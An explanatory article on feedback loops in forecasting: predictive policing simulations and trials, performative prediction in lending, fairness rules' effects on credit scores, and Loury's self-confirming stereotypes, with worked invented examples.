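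The Bogotá study includes no patrols, so it has no loop, and its errors would not grow from year to year. It shows only that the records can be wrong before any loop begins. Such errors would take patrols away from places where victims don't call the police, whoever lives there, so they would not necessarily send more police to minority neighbourhoods. In American data that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. This is hard to reconcile with Baumer and Lauritsen's finding that non-white victims report less, and suggests the direction of the error has to be measured city by city.

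### A year of forecasts in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) includes patrols in its simulation, which uses real crime records from Baltimore. It compares PredPol's published algorithm with two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month of crimes and the other on the past year. The maps represent traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where crime has recently been densest. They are made with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on the map at the site of each past crime and adds the bumps together.

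The data were 207,447 crimes that police had recorded in residential areas. The journal article dates them to 2019–2020 and the preprint to 2019–2022, but the simulation covers 300 days from 1 January 2019, with the previous year as its starting history. Each day, the system distributed officers among neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance between them. The next day's forecast added only the crimes that officers had detected or residents had reported. Policing never changed the crimes themselves, so any feedback came from which crimes were recorded.

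Semsar and colleagues ran every system in eight settings, 20 times each. The settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and either no reports from residents or reports of a random 40% of crimes. They measured three things:

- **Accuracy** was the share of crimes that the officers detected.
- **The racial gap** was the difference between Black and White neighbourhoods in their average share of officers. A second version compared each neighbourhood's share of officers with its share of crime. A "Black neighbourhood" was one where Black residents outnumbered every other group.
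- **Inequality between neighbourhoods** was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all neighbourhoods have the same value and approaches 1 when one neighbourhood has everything. They calculated it for the number of officers and for officers per crime.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate system in seven of the eight settings, had the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six, and had the least inequality between neighbourhoods in six. The one-month map had the most inequality between neighbourhoods in all eight.

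The trends over time were less favourable to PredPol. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. The next table gives the number of settings in which each measure got worse during the simulation.

| | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
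| Racial gap in officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality between neighbourhoods also grew fastest under PredPol in most settings. A city that tested it for a month could therefore judge it more favourably than it would after several years, although nobody knows whether the trend would continue.

The racial gap did not grow steadily. Wherever it narrowed, patrols were moving away from the group of neighbourhoods that had more police at the start. Suppose Black neighbourhoods begin with more officers and the forecasts gradually shift patrols to White ones. The gap shrinks to zero and then opens in the other direction. On a chart of the gap's size, the initial narrowing looks like an improvement in fairness.

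Semsar and colleagues attribute these reversals to changes in where crime happened. When reports begin to rise in a neighbourhood that the system had not ranked highly, officers slowly move there and spread out across the city for a while. Then they start detecting more crime in the new area, and patrols concentrate again. In the two-area urn, by contrast, the crime rates are fixed, so the expected drift is always towards the area with more crime. That result still describes the loop while the crime pattern stays the same, but Baltimore shows that the limit of 100% is a poor forecast for a real city, where the pattern can change long before the limit matters.

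Semsar and colleagues suggest that such reversals might recur with the seasons, which is plausible but untested, since 300 days is less than a full year. They stopped at 300 days because the feedback becomes hard to separate from real changes in crime over longer periods. The same problem affects the 300-day trends, though less severely.

The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes were in the data. With data on aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods in most settings. With data on all crimes, they moved towards White neighbourhoods, and the places that most often had too many police for their share of crime were mainly White, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most simulations. The Oakland pattern therefore does not reliably predict which group such software will burden.

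Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) list several simplifications in the preprint. They treated recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that happened, so any bias already in Baltimore's records counted as truth. They gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which removes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. They also assumed that patrols did not prevent any crime.

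### When patrols prevent the crime

If patrols prevent crime, a forecast that directs them is partly self-negating. In an invented example, area A has 10 burglaries a month without patrols and area B has 8. The department has one patrol, which prevents 30% of burglaries in the area it covers, and sends it to the area with the higher forecast. In the first month the patrol goes to A, which then has 7 burglaries while B has 8. A forecast that repeats last month's figures now ranks B higher, so the patrol moves to B. The next month A has 10 burglaries and B has 5.6, so the patrol moves back. It continues to alternate, and the monthly figures change because of where the department sends it. A's counterfactual base rate, the rate that would have held if nobody had used the forecast, is still 10 burglaries a month.

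*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loop a balancing loop, as opposed to a reinforcing one. Which kind dominates in policing depends on how much crime the patrols prevent and how much they discover.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) originally ran the Los Angeles trial to measure crime prevention, alongside a similar trial in Kent, England, and reported both in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. According to Brantingham and colleagues, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Only the 7.4% drop was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Patrol time was also not random, because officers visited the boxes on the maps when they were free, so a quiet day could produce both more patrolling and less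 crime.

Results elsewhere vary. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. They also cite one in Pittsburgh, where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with no sign that it had moved nearby. Officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so jailing offenders can hardly explain the drop.

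*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023), a working paper, has the most useful evidence on the loop because it covers prevention and discovery in the same boxes. It studies an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes used to make their daily forecasts. The software kept generating boxes from the old list of crimes, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers received before the change with similar boxes they did not receive afterwards, adjusting for each box's usual level of crime and its recent crimes.

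Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 box-shifts (one box during one shift), or nearly 30% of the average. Crime did not appear to move to the surrounding boxes. Traffic incidents, which mostly enter the records when an officer stops someone, seemed to increase, but the evidence was weak. Reports of gunfire also rose sharply, probably because officers were close enough to hear the shots or because residents were more willing to call. As Jabri points out, the direction of the feedback therefore depends on which crimes go into the forecast. Patrols make a box look safer the next day if the forecast uses burglaries, but can make it look worse if the forecast uses traffic offences or drug possession.

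Jabri's findings on race are less reassuring than those from Los Angeles. When officers received a box, arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell in and around it, but arrests of Black people did not. Arrests in traffic incidents also shifted towards Black people. The estimates rely on small numbers of arrests, and Jabri had no data on where the officers went.

The forecasts in this jurisdiction also moved around more than you would expect from a runaway loop. Over about nine months, the software, using its original list of crimes, put 1,924 boxes on the map at least once. Almost half of them appeared on fewer than six day shifts. Only about 120 appeared on more than 100, and those may have been places with a lot of crime.

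Deterrence complicates both sides of the argument about fairness norms. Extra discoveries make the recorded difference between two areas larger than the real one, which supports people who doubt the statistics. But if patrols prevent some burglaries in the area with more of them, the recorded difference will be smaller than it would be without the patrols. Someone who objects to citing the burglary figures because police produced them may then be objecting to figures that understate the difference.

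### Where police use these forecasts in 2026

According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, PredPol became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and another supplier of police technology has since acquired it. Semsar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Baltimore's police began using predictive models around 2018 and that the city was increasing its use of AI in law enforcement. In 2021, Akpinar and colleagues described such systems as widespread in Europe, the United Kingdom and China.

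Some American police forces have also tried risk terrain modelling, an open method that uses a place's risk factors as well as its past crimes. The R Street Institute cites research in which measures tailored to the places identified by the method reduced crime in cities including Colorado Springs, Kansas City and Newark.

The number of departments that use place-based forecasts today is uncertain, and counting them may become harder. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker, Bueermann, expected that forecasting tools could become an integral part of general police software. A department might then use forecasts without buying a product with "predictive" in its name.

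### How to measure the loop directly

Jabri's study suggests a fairly simple experiment. Each shift, the software would list the riskiest boxes in every district as usual, but officers would receive only a random half of them. Researchers would follow the software's forecasts for all the listed boxes over the next few weeks. The two halves start with the same average risk. If the boxes given to officers go on to get higher forecasts than the withheld ones, the loop is reinforcing, and if they get lower forecasts, it is balancing. Trackers in patrol cars would show whether officers had gone to the boxes they were given.

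To explain why the two halves diverged, researchers would need to supplement the forecasts with a survey asking residents and businesses near both sets of boxes about crimes they had suffered, including unreported ones. If the survey shows equal crime but the police records do not, the patrols have changed how much crime gets recorded. If the survey shows less crime near the patrolled boxes, the patrols have prevented some. Drug possession usually has no victim to ask, so it would need a separate survey of drug use.

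At the crime rates in Jabri's data, detecting a reduction of 3 incidents per 1,000 would take roughly 14,000 box-shifts in each half. A force with ten districts and 24 boxes in each could collect both halves in about four months of day shifts. Detecting slow drift of the kind in the urn model would take longer and require randomising whole districts. Some districts would retrain their forecasts on their own new records, and others would keep the forecasts they started with. Each district would have to use only its own data, because shared records would carry the feedback from one group into the other, as they did in Los Angeles.

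## Loans: a forecast that raises the default rate

A bank learns about a missed payment wherever the borrower lives, whereas police find some crimes only where they patrol. The bank's records of defaults on its own loans are therefore fairly complete, and the main worry is an outcome effect, in which a high risk score raises the interest rate and so makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this example when they introduced the mathematical theory of performative prediction. They had no data on it, and the numbers in the examples below are invented. Finding out whether real loan prices have this effect requires an experiment.

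### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1954, two papers gave a formal reply to Morgenstern's pessimism about economic forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was about prices, and Simon's paper was about election forecasts, which can win votes for the leading candidate or for the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner simplify the argument the two papers share.

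A forecast can affect the outcome only if the forecaster publishes it. The response curve R gives the outcome R(q) that follows once people have reacted to a published forecast q. The forecast comes true if R(q) = q.

Suppose voters like an underdog, so a candidate's vote share is 70% minus 0.4 times the share a pollster announces for her. If the pollster announces 60%, she gets 46%, and the forecast is 14 points too high. But if the pollster announces 50%, she gets 50%, and the forecast is correct.

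Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that some forecast matches the outcome it produces whenever the response curve has no jumps. The curve fits in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. A forecast is right wherever the curve meets the diagonal, because forecast and outcome are equal there. Since the outcome can't be below 0 or above 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0 and ends on or below it at a forecast of 1. A curve with no jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

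So Morgenstern was wrong that a public forecast must make itself false. But the argument proves only that a correct forecast exists. There may be several, and the proof gives no reason to think that a forecaster will find one, or that people will be better off if she does.

### A loan that costs more because it is risky

Suppose a bank makes one forecast of default for a whole class of similar applicants and sets their interest rate accordingly. Its response curve is

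default rate = 0.10 + 0.5 × announced risk.

Here, "announcing" a risk just means pricing the loan to match it. Each extra percentage point of announced risk raises the default rate by half a percentage point.

The bank first forecasts a 10% default rate. At the price based on that forecast, 15% of borrowers default, so its analysts conclude that the forecast was too low and retrain the model to forecast 15%. Then 17.5% default. The next forecasts are 17.5% and 18.75%, and the gap to 20% keeps halving until the forecast settles there. Because 20% of borrowers then default, the forecast is calibrated and further retraining changes nothing. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find no fault in it, yet only 10% of the same borrowers would have defaulted at the bank's lowest price.

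The 20% forecast isn't even the most accurate one the bank could make. If a share r of borrowers default and the bank forecasts q for all of them, the average squared error is

r × (1 − q)² + (1 − r) × q².

Putting 0.10 + 0.5q in place of r reduces this to 0.10 + 0.30q, so the error rises steadily with the announced risk.

| Announced risk | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
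| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.22 |

A forecast of 0% has the lowest error because rare defaults are easier to predict, although it is uncalibrated, since 10% of borrowers still default. A bank that forecasts 0% is wrong about one borrower in ten, while one that correctly forecasts 20% still does not know which fifth of its borrowers will default.

Retraining would never lead the bank to a forecast of 0%. While it announces 20%, 20% of the loans in its data default, and on those data a forecast of 0% has an error of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the effect of changing a model into learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Switching from 20% to 0% raises the error on the current data by 0.04, but the fall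 in defaults then lowers the error by 0.10.

Steering can also harm borrowers. Suppose a riskier class of applicants defaults at a rate of 0.40 + 0.5 × announced risk. The calibrated forecast for them is 80%, again with an error of 0.16. But the error is now lowest if the bank announces 100%, which raises the default rate to 90% and reduces the error to 0.10. A bank that cared only about accuracy would treat all these applicants as certain to default, and so push more of them into default. Minimizing error might not be profitable either, because the lowest price in the first example might not cover the bank's losses from the 10% who default.

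It is tempting to say that the 20% forecast doubled the default rate, but the curve alone doesn't show that. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models forecasts that pull the outcome towards themselves with the formula

R(q) = αq + (1 − α)p,

where p is the probability before anyone makes a forecast and α is the strength of the pull. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.20, this is exactly the loan curve. On this reading, 20% of borrowers would have defaulted without any forecast, and announcing 20% changed nothing.

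Both stories fit the same curve because having no forecast is different from announcing 0%. A bank without a model must still set a price. Without the forecast, the default rate would be 10% if the bank charged everyone its lowest price, and 20% if it charged everyone the price it now charges for a 20% risk. Anyone who blames the forecast for the defaults therefore has to specify what the bank would have charged without it.

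### Stability and optimality in general

A real lender gives applicants different forecasts based on their income, debts and payment history. Perdomo and colleagues extended the theory to models that do this. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, such as the weight it gives to income. The distribution D(θ) describes the applicants and outcomes the lender sees once it uses model θ. In the loan example, θ is just the announced risk.

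Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average error, or loss, of model θ on the data that arise when the lender uses model φ. The performative risk of θ is its error on its own data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

This gives two ways for a model to be best:

- θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′.
- θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

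To test whether θ is stable, a lender evaluates every rival model on the data that θ produced, so it can use its existing records. To test whether θ is optimal, the lender has to evaluate each rival on the data that rival would produce, which it can't know without using the rival or having a good model of how borrowers respond. In the loan example, the 20% forecast is stable and the 0% forecast is optimal.

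The difference between stable and optimal forecasts can matter for groups. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin that also works with two groups of people. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other would have some outcome if the model forecast 50% for everyone. Each point that a group's forecast rises above 50% adds 0.2 points to its actual rate, and each point below subtracts 0.2. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates they produce. The forecasts with the lowest error are about 83% and 17%, which produce actual rates of about 77% and 23%. The optimal model therefore exaggerates the gap between the groups, and also makes the actual gap larger than the stable model does.

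### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce can differ by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Raising the default rate from 15% to 20% moves 5% of borrowers from "repaid", coded 0, to "defaulted", coded 1, so the earth mover's distance is 0.05. In the loan example, a one-point change in the forecast changes the default rate by half a point, so ε is 0.5.

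The other two symbols describe the loss function. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. A high value means the loss rises quickly on either side of the best model, so retraining has a clear target. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. For the squared error (y − q)², where y is the outcome, both are 2.

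The ratio γ/β is therefore 1, and retraining converges because ε is 0.5, which is less than 1. By the same theorem, each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. That factor is 0.5 here, which is why the gap halved each time. If each announced point added 0.9 points of defaults, the forecast would still converge, but each round would close only a tenth of the gap.

If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome always happens if the forecast is below 50% and never happens otherwise. This could describe a group of borrowers who would all default without help, and a charity that rescues those whose announced risk is at least 50%. A forecast of 100% leads to no defaults, so the retrained model forecasts 0%. Then everyone defaults, and the next forecast is 100% again. No forecast is stable,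 because the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

Jumps like this are common, because institutions often act only when a score passes a cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can handle them by randomising. Roughly, she looks for a forecast at which her past errors on similar forecasts cancel out, announces it, observes the outcome and repeats. For each later case, she picks one of the forecasting rules from this process at random. After n cases, her remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly as 1/√n, whatever the shape of the response curve. The result covers only forecasts that change the outcome and nothing else, so it excludes, for example, cases where applicants alter their finances to get a better score.

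This is a much stronger reply to Morgenstern than the one from 1954, because it includes a method for finding the forecast. But Perdomo also shows that calibration may be worth little. In his example, the actual rate is one point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. Randomising between 50% and a forecast slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is about 0.25, as large as that of the worst fixed forecast on that curve. Announcing 0% or 100% would give an error of only 0.01.

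In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) also found that stable models can be far from optimal. They identified conditions under which the performative risk is convex, meaning it has a single valley. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill will then find the optimal model.

This matters little if the forecast has only a small effect. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If the loan curve were 0.19 + 0.05 × announced risk, the stable forecast would still be 20%. The optimal forecast would be 18.3%, with 19.9% of borrowers defaulting. It would reduce the squared error by less than 0.001, so a lender with a curve that flat could ignore performativity.

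### Two correct forecasts for the same borrowers

Suppose the bank has a cheap loan and an expensive one, and offers the expensive one to everybody with an announced risk of 20% or more. The default rate is 10% on the cheap loan and 40% on the expensive one. Announcing a 10% risk therefore leads to 10% defaults, and announcing 40% leads to 40%, so both forecasts are calibrated and stable.

Imagine two groups, A and B, that both have this curve. The bank starts by forecasting default rates of 15% for A and 25% for B, perhaps because of a few unlucky loans in its old records. Members of A get the cheap loan and 10% default, while members of B get the expensive one and 40% default. After one round of retraining, the bank forecasts 10% for A and 40% for B, and its forecasts for both groups are correct from then on.

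Members of B now default four times as often as members of A, although they would default no more often on the same loan. The bank's records contain no evidence of this, because no member of B ever gets the cheap loan. The same thing can happen without a statistical model when people hold self-confirming beliefs about a group.

Suppose a fairness law requires the bank to use one forecast for everyone, based on its overall default rate. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate is 25%, so everyone gets the expensive loan and 40% of each group defaults. But if fewer than a third of borrowers belong to B, the overall rate is below 20%, so everyone gets the cheap loan and B's default rate falls to 10%. Depending on the sizes of the groups, the law removes the difference by harming A or by helping B. Either way, it doesn't require anyone to deny that B used to default more often.

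### Do loan terms change default?

The loan curve depends on how much the bank raises the interest rate for each extra point of announced risk and how much each extra point of interest raises defaults. A bank knows how it sets interest rates, but it can't easily learn from its ordinary records how those rates affect defaults, because the borrowers who pay high rates are the ones it already considered risky.

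Karlan and Zinman (2009) dealt with this problem in *Observing Unobservables* by running an experiment with a consumer lender in South Africa. The lender sent former clients loan offers with randomly chosen interest rates. After accepting, some clients learned they would pay a lower rate than the letter had offered. Some also learned they would get cheaper loans in future if they repaid this one.

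The surprise discount makes it possible to tell an outcome effect from a selection effect. Borrowers who accepted the same offer but paid different rates should be similar people, so any difference in their defaults comes from the rate. Borrowers who paid the same rate after accepting different offers may differ, because a high offer puts off some people and not others.

Karlan and Zinman found stronger evidence that loan terms changed borrowers' behaviour than that offers of high interest rates attracted riskier borrowers. The clearest effect was that promising cheaper loans in future reduced default. The evidence that a higher rate by itself caused defaults was weaker, so the experiment gives little support for an effect as strong as the one in the invented example. The borrowers were former clients whom the lender already knew, so new applicants might respond differently.

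The simulations in the theoretical papers can't settle this. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a real credit dataset, but they assumed that applicants changed details such as their number of open credit lines without affecting whether they defaulted. In line with the theory, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model and failed to converge when they responded strongly.

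The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* reports no known real-world dataset that records how data change across a range of deployed models. Collecting one would be slow and expensive, and perhaps unethical. Data from a single model aren't enough, because if every applicant with the same characteristics got the same forecast, a lender can't tell from the records what a different forecast would have done. The survey describes Lin and Zrnic's method of deploying randomly chosen models, using the results to estimate how the data respond, and then looking for the model with the lowest performative risk. A bank using this method would give similar applicants different prices at random, much as the South African lender did.

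The survey also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to make the forecast depend on the interest rate. The model would report, for example, a 12% risk of default at one interest rate and a 20% risk at another, rather than a single risk for each applicant. Changing the interest rate would then no longer make the forecast wrong. The forecasts would also show how much of a group's default rate comes from what the bank charges. But the bank would need to have tried different interest rates on similar people, and applicants might still change their finances to suit the model.

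The loop is hard to notice when people respond slowly. Most of the theory assumes that people have fully reacted before the lender retrains, but the survey covers models in which only part of the population reacts in each period. Suppose that in the original loan example 10% of borrowers default at first, and only a fifth of the full change happens each year. After the bank announces 10%, defaults rise to 11% in the first year instead of 15%. The bank then retrains and announces 11%, and defaults rise to 11.9%. The forecast is never wrong by more than one point, so the errors look like ordinary drift in the economy, but after ten years the default rate is about 16.5%.

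### When a fairness rule lowers credit scores

In the examples so far, a high forecast harms borrowers by making loans expensive. But a loan can also harm a borrower who can't repay it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens to a disadvantaged group's credit scores when a fairness rule changes who gets loans. In the paper's model, a borrower's score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same on average.

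They compared a bank that only maximises profit with banks that also follow one of two fairness rules. Under equal lending rates, the bank must lend to the same share of each group. Under equal opportunity, it must lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

An invented example shows how these rules can help or harm. Group A has 1,000 members: 300 of them have a 90% chance of repaying, 300 have a 70% chance and 400 have a 40% chance. Everyone in group B has a 90% chance. Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score, and defaulting subtracts 100. The bank earns $10 on a repaid loan and loses $40 on a default.

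The bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, but a loan raises a borrower's score on average if that chance is above 67%. A loan to someone with a 70% chance would therefore, on average, raise their score and lose the bank money. If the bank lends only to the top 300 members of A, the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. If it lends to the top 600, the average rises by 12. The gain shrinks as the bank also lends to people with a 40% chance, and if it lends to everyone, the average falls by 4 points. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between lending and scores the outcome curve.

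How far the bank goes depends on the size of group B. The table shows the change in group A's average score under each rule.

| Members of group B | Profit only | Equal lending rates | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +10.5 | +12 | +12 |
| 5,000 | +10.5 | −4 | +12 |
| 9,000 | +10.5 | −4 | −4 |

With 9,000 people in group B, cutting its lending rate by one percentage point would cost the bank $450 in profit, while ten extra loans to the riskiest members of A cost only $200. The bank therefore equalises lending rates by lending to everyone in both groups, and A's average score falls. With 2,000 people in B, the same cut would cost only $100, so the bank lends to 60% of each group, including the members of A with a 70% chance of repaying but none of those with a 40% chance.

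Liu and colleagues proved in general that both fairness rules can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Neither rule is always better. Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a rule. This can happen when the group is very unequal internally, so that the people who would repay mostly have high scores and already get loans. In simulations with American credit scores from 2003, the rules had the kinds of effects the theory predicted.

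In their model, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers the group's average score. But this holds only if the bank is more cautious than its borrowers should be. A lender that makes money from late fees might profit from loans that harm its customers.

The case for a fairness rule is stronger if the bank underestimates group A's scores. The bank then lends too little to A to begin with, and Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules help in a wider range of situations. They also consider dropping the rule and choosing the lending rate that most improves group A's scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example above, the bank would lend to the top 600 members of A, at a cost of $1,500, and could still lend to everyone in B. To choose that rate, the bank needs a good estimate of how loans affect scores, so it again faces the problem of measuring the response.

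The model covers only one round of lending, but the lower scores would carry into the next. If equal lending rates lead to many defaults in group A, a model trained on the results may forecast a higher risk for the group than before. A rule that kept the bank from acting on a difference between the groups would then have widened it.

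## Taxis and supermarkets: beliefs that make themselves true

Even without software, people predict how members of a group will behave, and they act on those predictions when they decide whom to pick up, hire or promote. *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality* (2002), by the American economist Glenn Loury, contains a well-known example about taxi drivers, in which a belief about a group becomes accurate because people act on it. Loury took the example from the debate about racial profiling.

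### The riders who give up

Taxi drivers in a big city avoid young Black men because they fear being robbed. Loury asks readers to suppose that crime statistics support this fear, so that a young Black man who hails a taxi really is more likely to rob the driver than an older white woman. He then points out that this could be true even if no racial group were more inclined to rob taxi drivers than any other.

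His explanation is that a long wait probably discourages honest riders more than people who plan to rob the driver, because only the honest riders can get what they want by taking the bus instead.

Loury gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 members of a group want a taxi one evening, and 20 of them plan to rob the driver, the same 2% as in every other group. Because drivers often pass this group by, 80% of its honest riders give up on taxis, but only 10% of its robbers do.

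| | Would like a taxi | Give up | Still hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest riders | 980 | 784 | 196 |
| Robbers | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 786 | 214 |
| Robbers' share | 2% | | 8.4% |

If a driver thinks about one in twelve of the people in the group who hail taxis is a robber, the driver is right. The figure is one in fifty for people hailing taxis in the other groups, whose members get a taxi quickly and have no reason to give up.

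The drivers' caution created a selection effect by changing who hailed taxis. It did not turn anyone into a robber, and it even put off two of the twenty. As a result, members of this group who hail taxis are more often robbers, but members of the group as a whole are not.

The size of the effect depends on how much more persistent robbers are than honest riders. In the example, 90% of robbers and 20% of honest riders keep trying, so the odds that a hailing rider is a robber are 4.5 times the odds in the whole group. If both gave up equally often, the rate among hailing riders would stay at 2% and the drivers' experience would contradict their belief. If robbers gave up more readily, perhaps because they didn't want to be seen waiting on a corner, the belief would be self-negating. Loury's assumption that robbers are more willing to wait is plausible, but he has no data on it.

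The belief can also persist after its original cause is gone. In Current Affairs' *A Contentious Conversation on Systemic Racism in America* (2021), Loury's interviewer begins the story with prejudiced drivers in 1952. A driver who started decades later with no opinion about the group could still learn from his own fares that its riders were riskier, and start passing them by too.

Loury compares this to a belief that sunspots move share prices. If enough investors trade on that belief, prices will follow sunspot activity, and even a sceptical investor would be wise to track it.

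### Why identical groups can end up with different skills

The taxi drivers affect which members of a group they meet, but they don't change the members themselves. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled an outcome effect, in which employers' beliefs about a group change how many of its members acquire a skill. The model works like this:

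1. Workers from two groups, B and W, decide whether to train for a demanding job. Training costs some people more than others, but the range of costs is the same in both groups.
2. Employers then meet the workers. They can see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, such as an interview, but not whether the worker has trained.
3. Each employer has a belief about what share of each group has trained. The lower that share, the better the test result she demands from the group's members.
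4. Workers know what standard they will face when they decide whether to train. They train if the better chance of getting the job is worth the cost.

Write π for the share of a group that employers believe has trained, s(π) for the standard they set as a result, and T(s) for the share that trains when it faces standard s. A belief confirms itself if

π = T(s(π)).

This is the condition for a stable forecast in the loan example, with the employers' belief replacing the bank's forecast. It can have several solutions. Few people train if the standard is so low that almost everyone gets the job, or so high that almost nobody does, and training is most common somewhere in between. The belief that nobody in a group has trained always confirms itself, because employers then give nobody in the group the job, so nobody in it has a reason to train.

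Coate and Loury also worked through a simple version in which the test result is a pass, a fail or unclear. The numbers below are invented. Training costs between $0 and $10,000, with workers spread evenly over that range. The demanding job is worth $10,000 more to a worker than the ordinary one. 60% of trained workers pass and 40% get an unclear result, while 80% of untrained workers fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer gains $5,000 by giving the demanding job to a trained worker and loses $20,000 by giving it to an untrained one.

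Employers accept everyone who passes and reject everyone who fails. Their beliefs matter only for the unclear results.

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe has trained | 80% | 60% |
| Unclear results per 1,000 workers | 320 trained, 40 untrained | 240 trained, 80 untrained |
| Employers' gain from accepting them | +$800,000 | −$400,000 |
| Employers' decision on unclear results | accept | reject |
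| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Share that trains | 80% | 60% |
| Share that gets the job | 84% | 36% |

For a member of W, training raises the chance of a $10,000 benefit by 80 percentage points, which is worth $8,000. Training costs less than that for 80% of W, so they train. For a member of B, training is worth only $6,000, so 60% train, and the employers' beliefs about both groups are correct.

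Yet the groups started out identical. If employers had begun by believing that 70% of B had trained, accepting B's unclear results would have been profitable, 80% of B would have trained, as in W, and the groups would have stayed equal. Employers would also have earned $3.2 million per 1,000 members of B, instead of the $1.8 million they earn when they reject the unclear results. Coate and Loury proved that, in their model, whenever more than one belief about a group would confirm itself, workers and employers are both better off with the more optimistic one.

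The model shows that an employer's accurate experience of two groups doesn't prove they differed before employers began treating them differently, though it leaves open whether any actual skill gap arose from such treatment.

### When a hiring preference removes the stereotype

One remedy is to require employers to treat workers with the same test result alike. Coate and Loury note that both groups would then have the same reason to train, the gap would close, and employers would revise their beliefs. But a regulator enforcing this rule would need to know everything an employer knows about each candidate. Coate and Loury therefore studied a rule that is easier to check, which requires employers to give the demanding job to the same share of each group.

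Suppose B makes up 5% of the workers in the example. Employers have to raise the share of B's members who get the job from 36% to 84%. Since B is small, they lose less by accepting more of its members than by turning away members of W. They accept every member of B whose result is unclear and half of those who fail. An untrained member of B now has a 60% chance of getting the job, so training adds only 40 percentage points, and only 40% of B train. When employers notice this, they have to accept two-thirds of those who fail to reach 84%. Training then falls to 27%, and it keeps falling towards 20%.

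In both groups, 84% of members end up in the job, but employers now correctly believe that a member of B is a quarter as likely to have trained as a member of W. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. If the government withdrew the rule, B's share in the job would eventually return to 36%.

The same rule can also work as intended. Suppose the demanding job is worth only $5,000 more to workers, and an employer gains $10,000 from a trained worker and loses $10,000 on an untrained one. Without the rule, 40% of W and 30% of B train. To comply with it, employers accept every member of B with an unclear result but only one in seven of those who fail. This makes training worth more to members of B than before, and the share that trains rises to 34%, which is enough to make accepting those with unclear results profitable. If the government then dropped the rule, B would still catch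 up with W at 40%.

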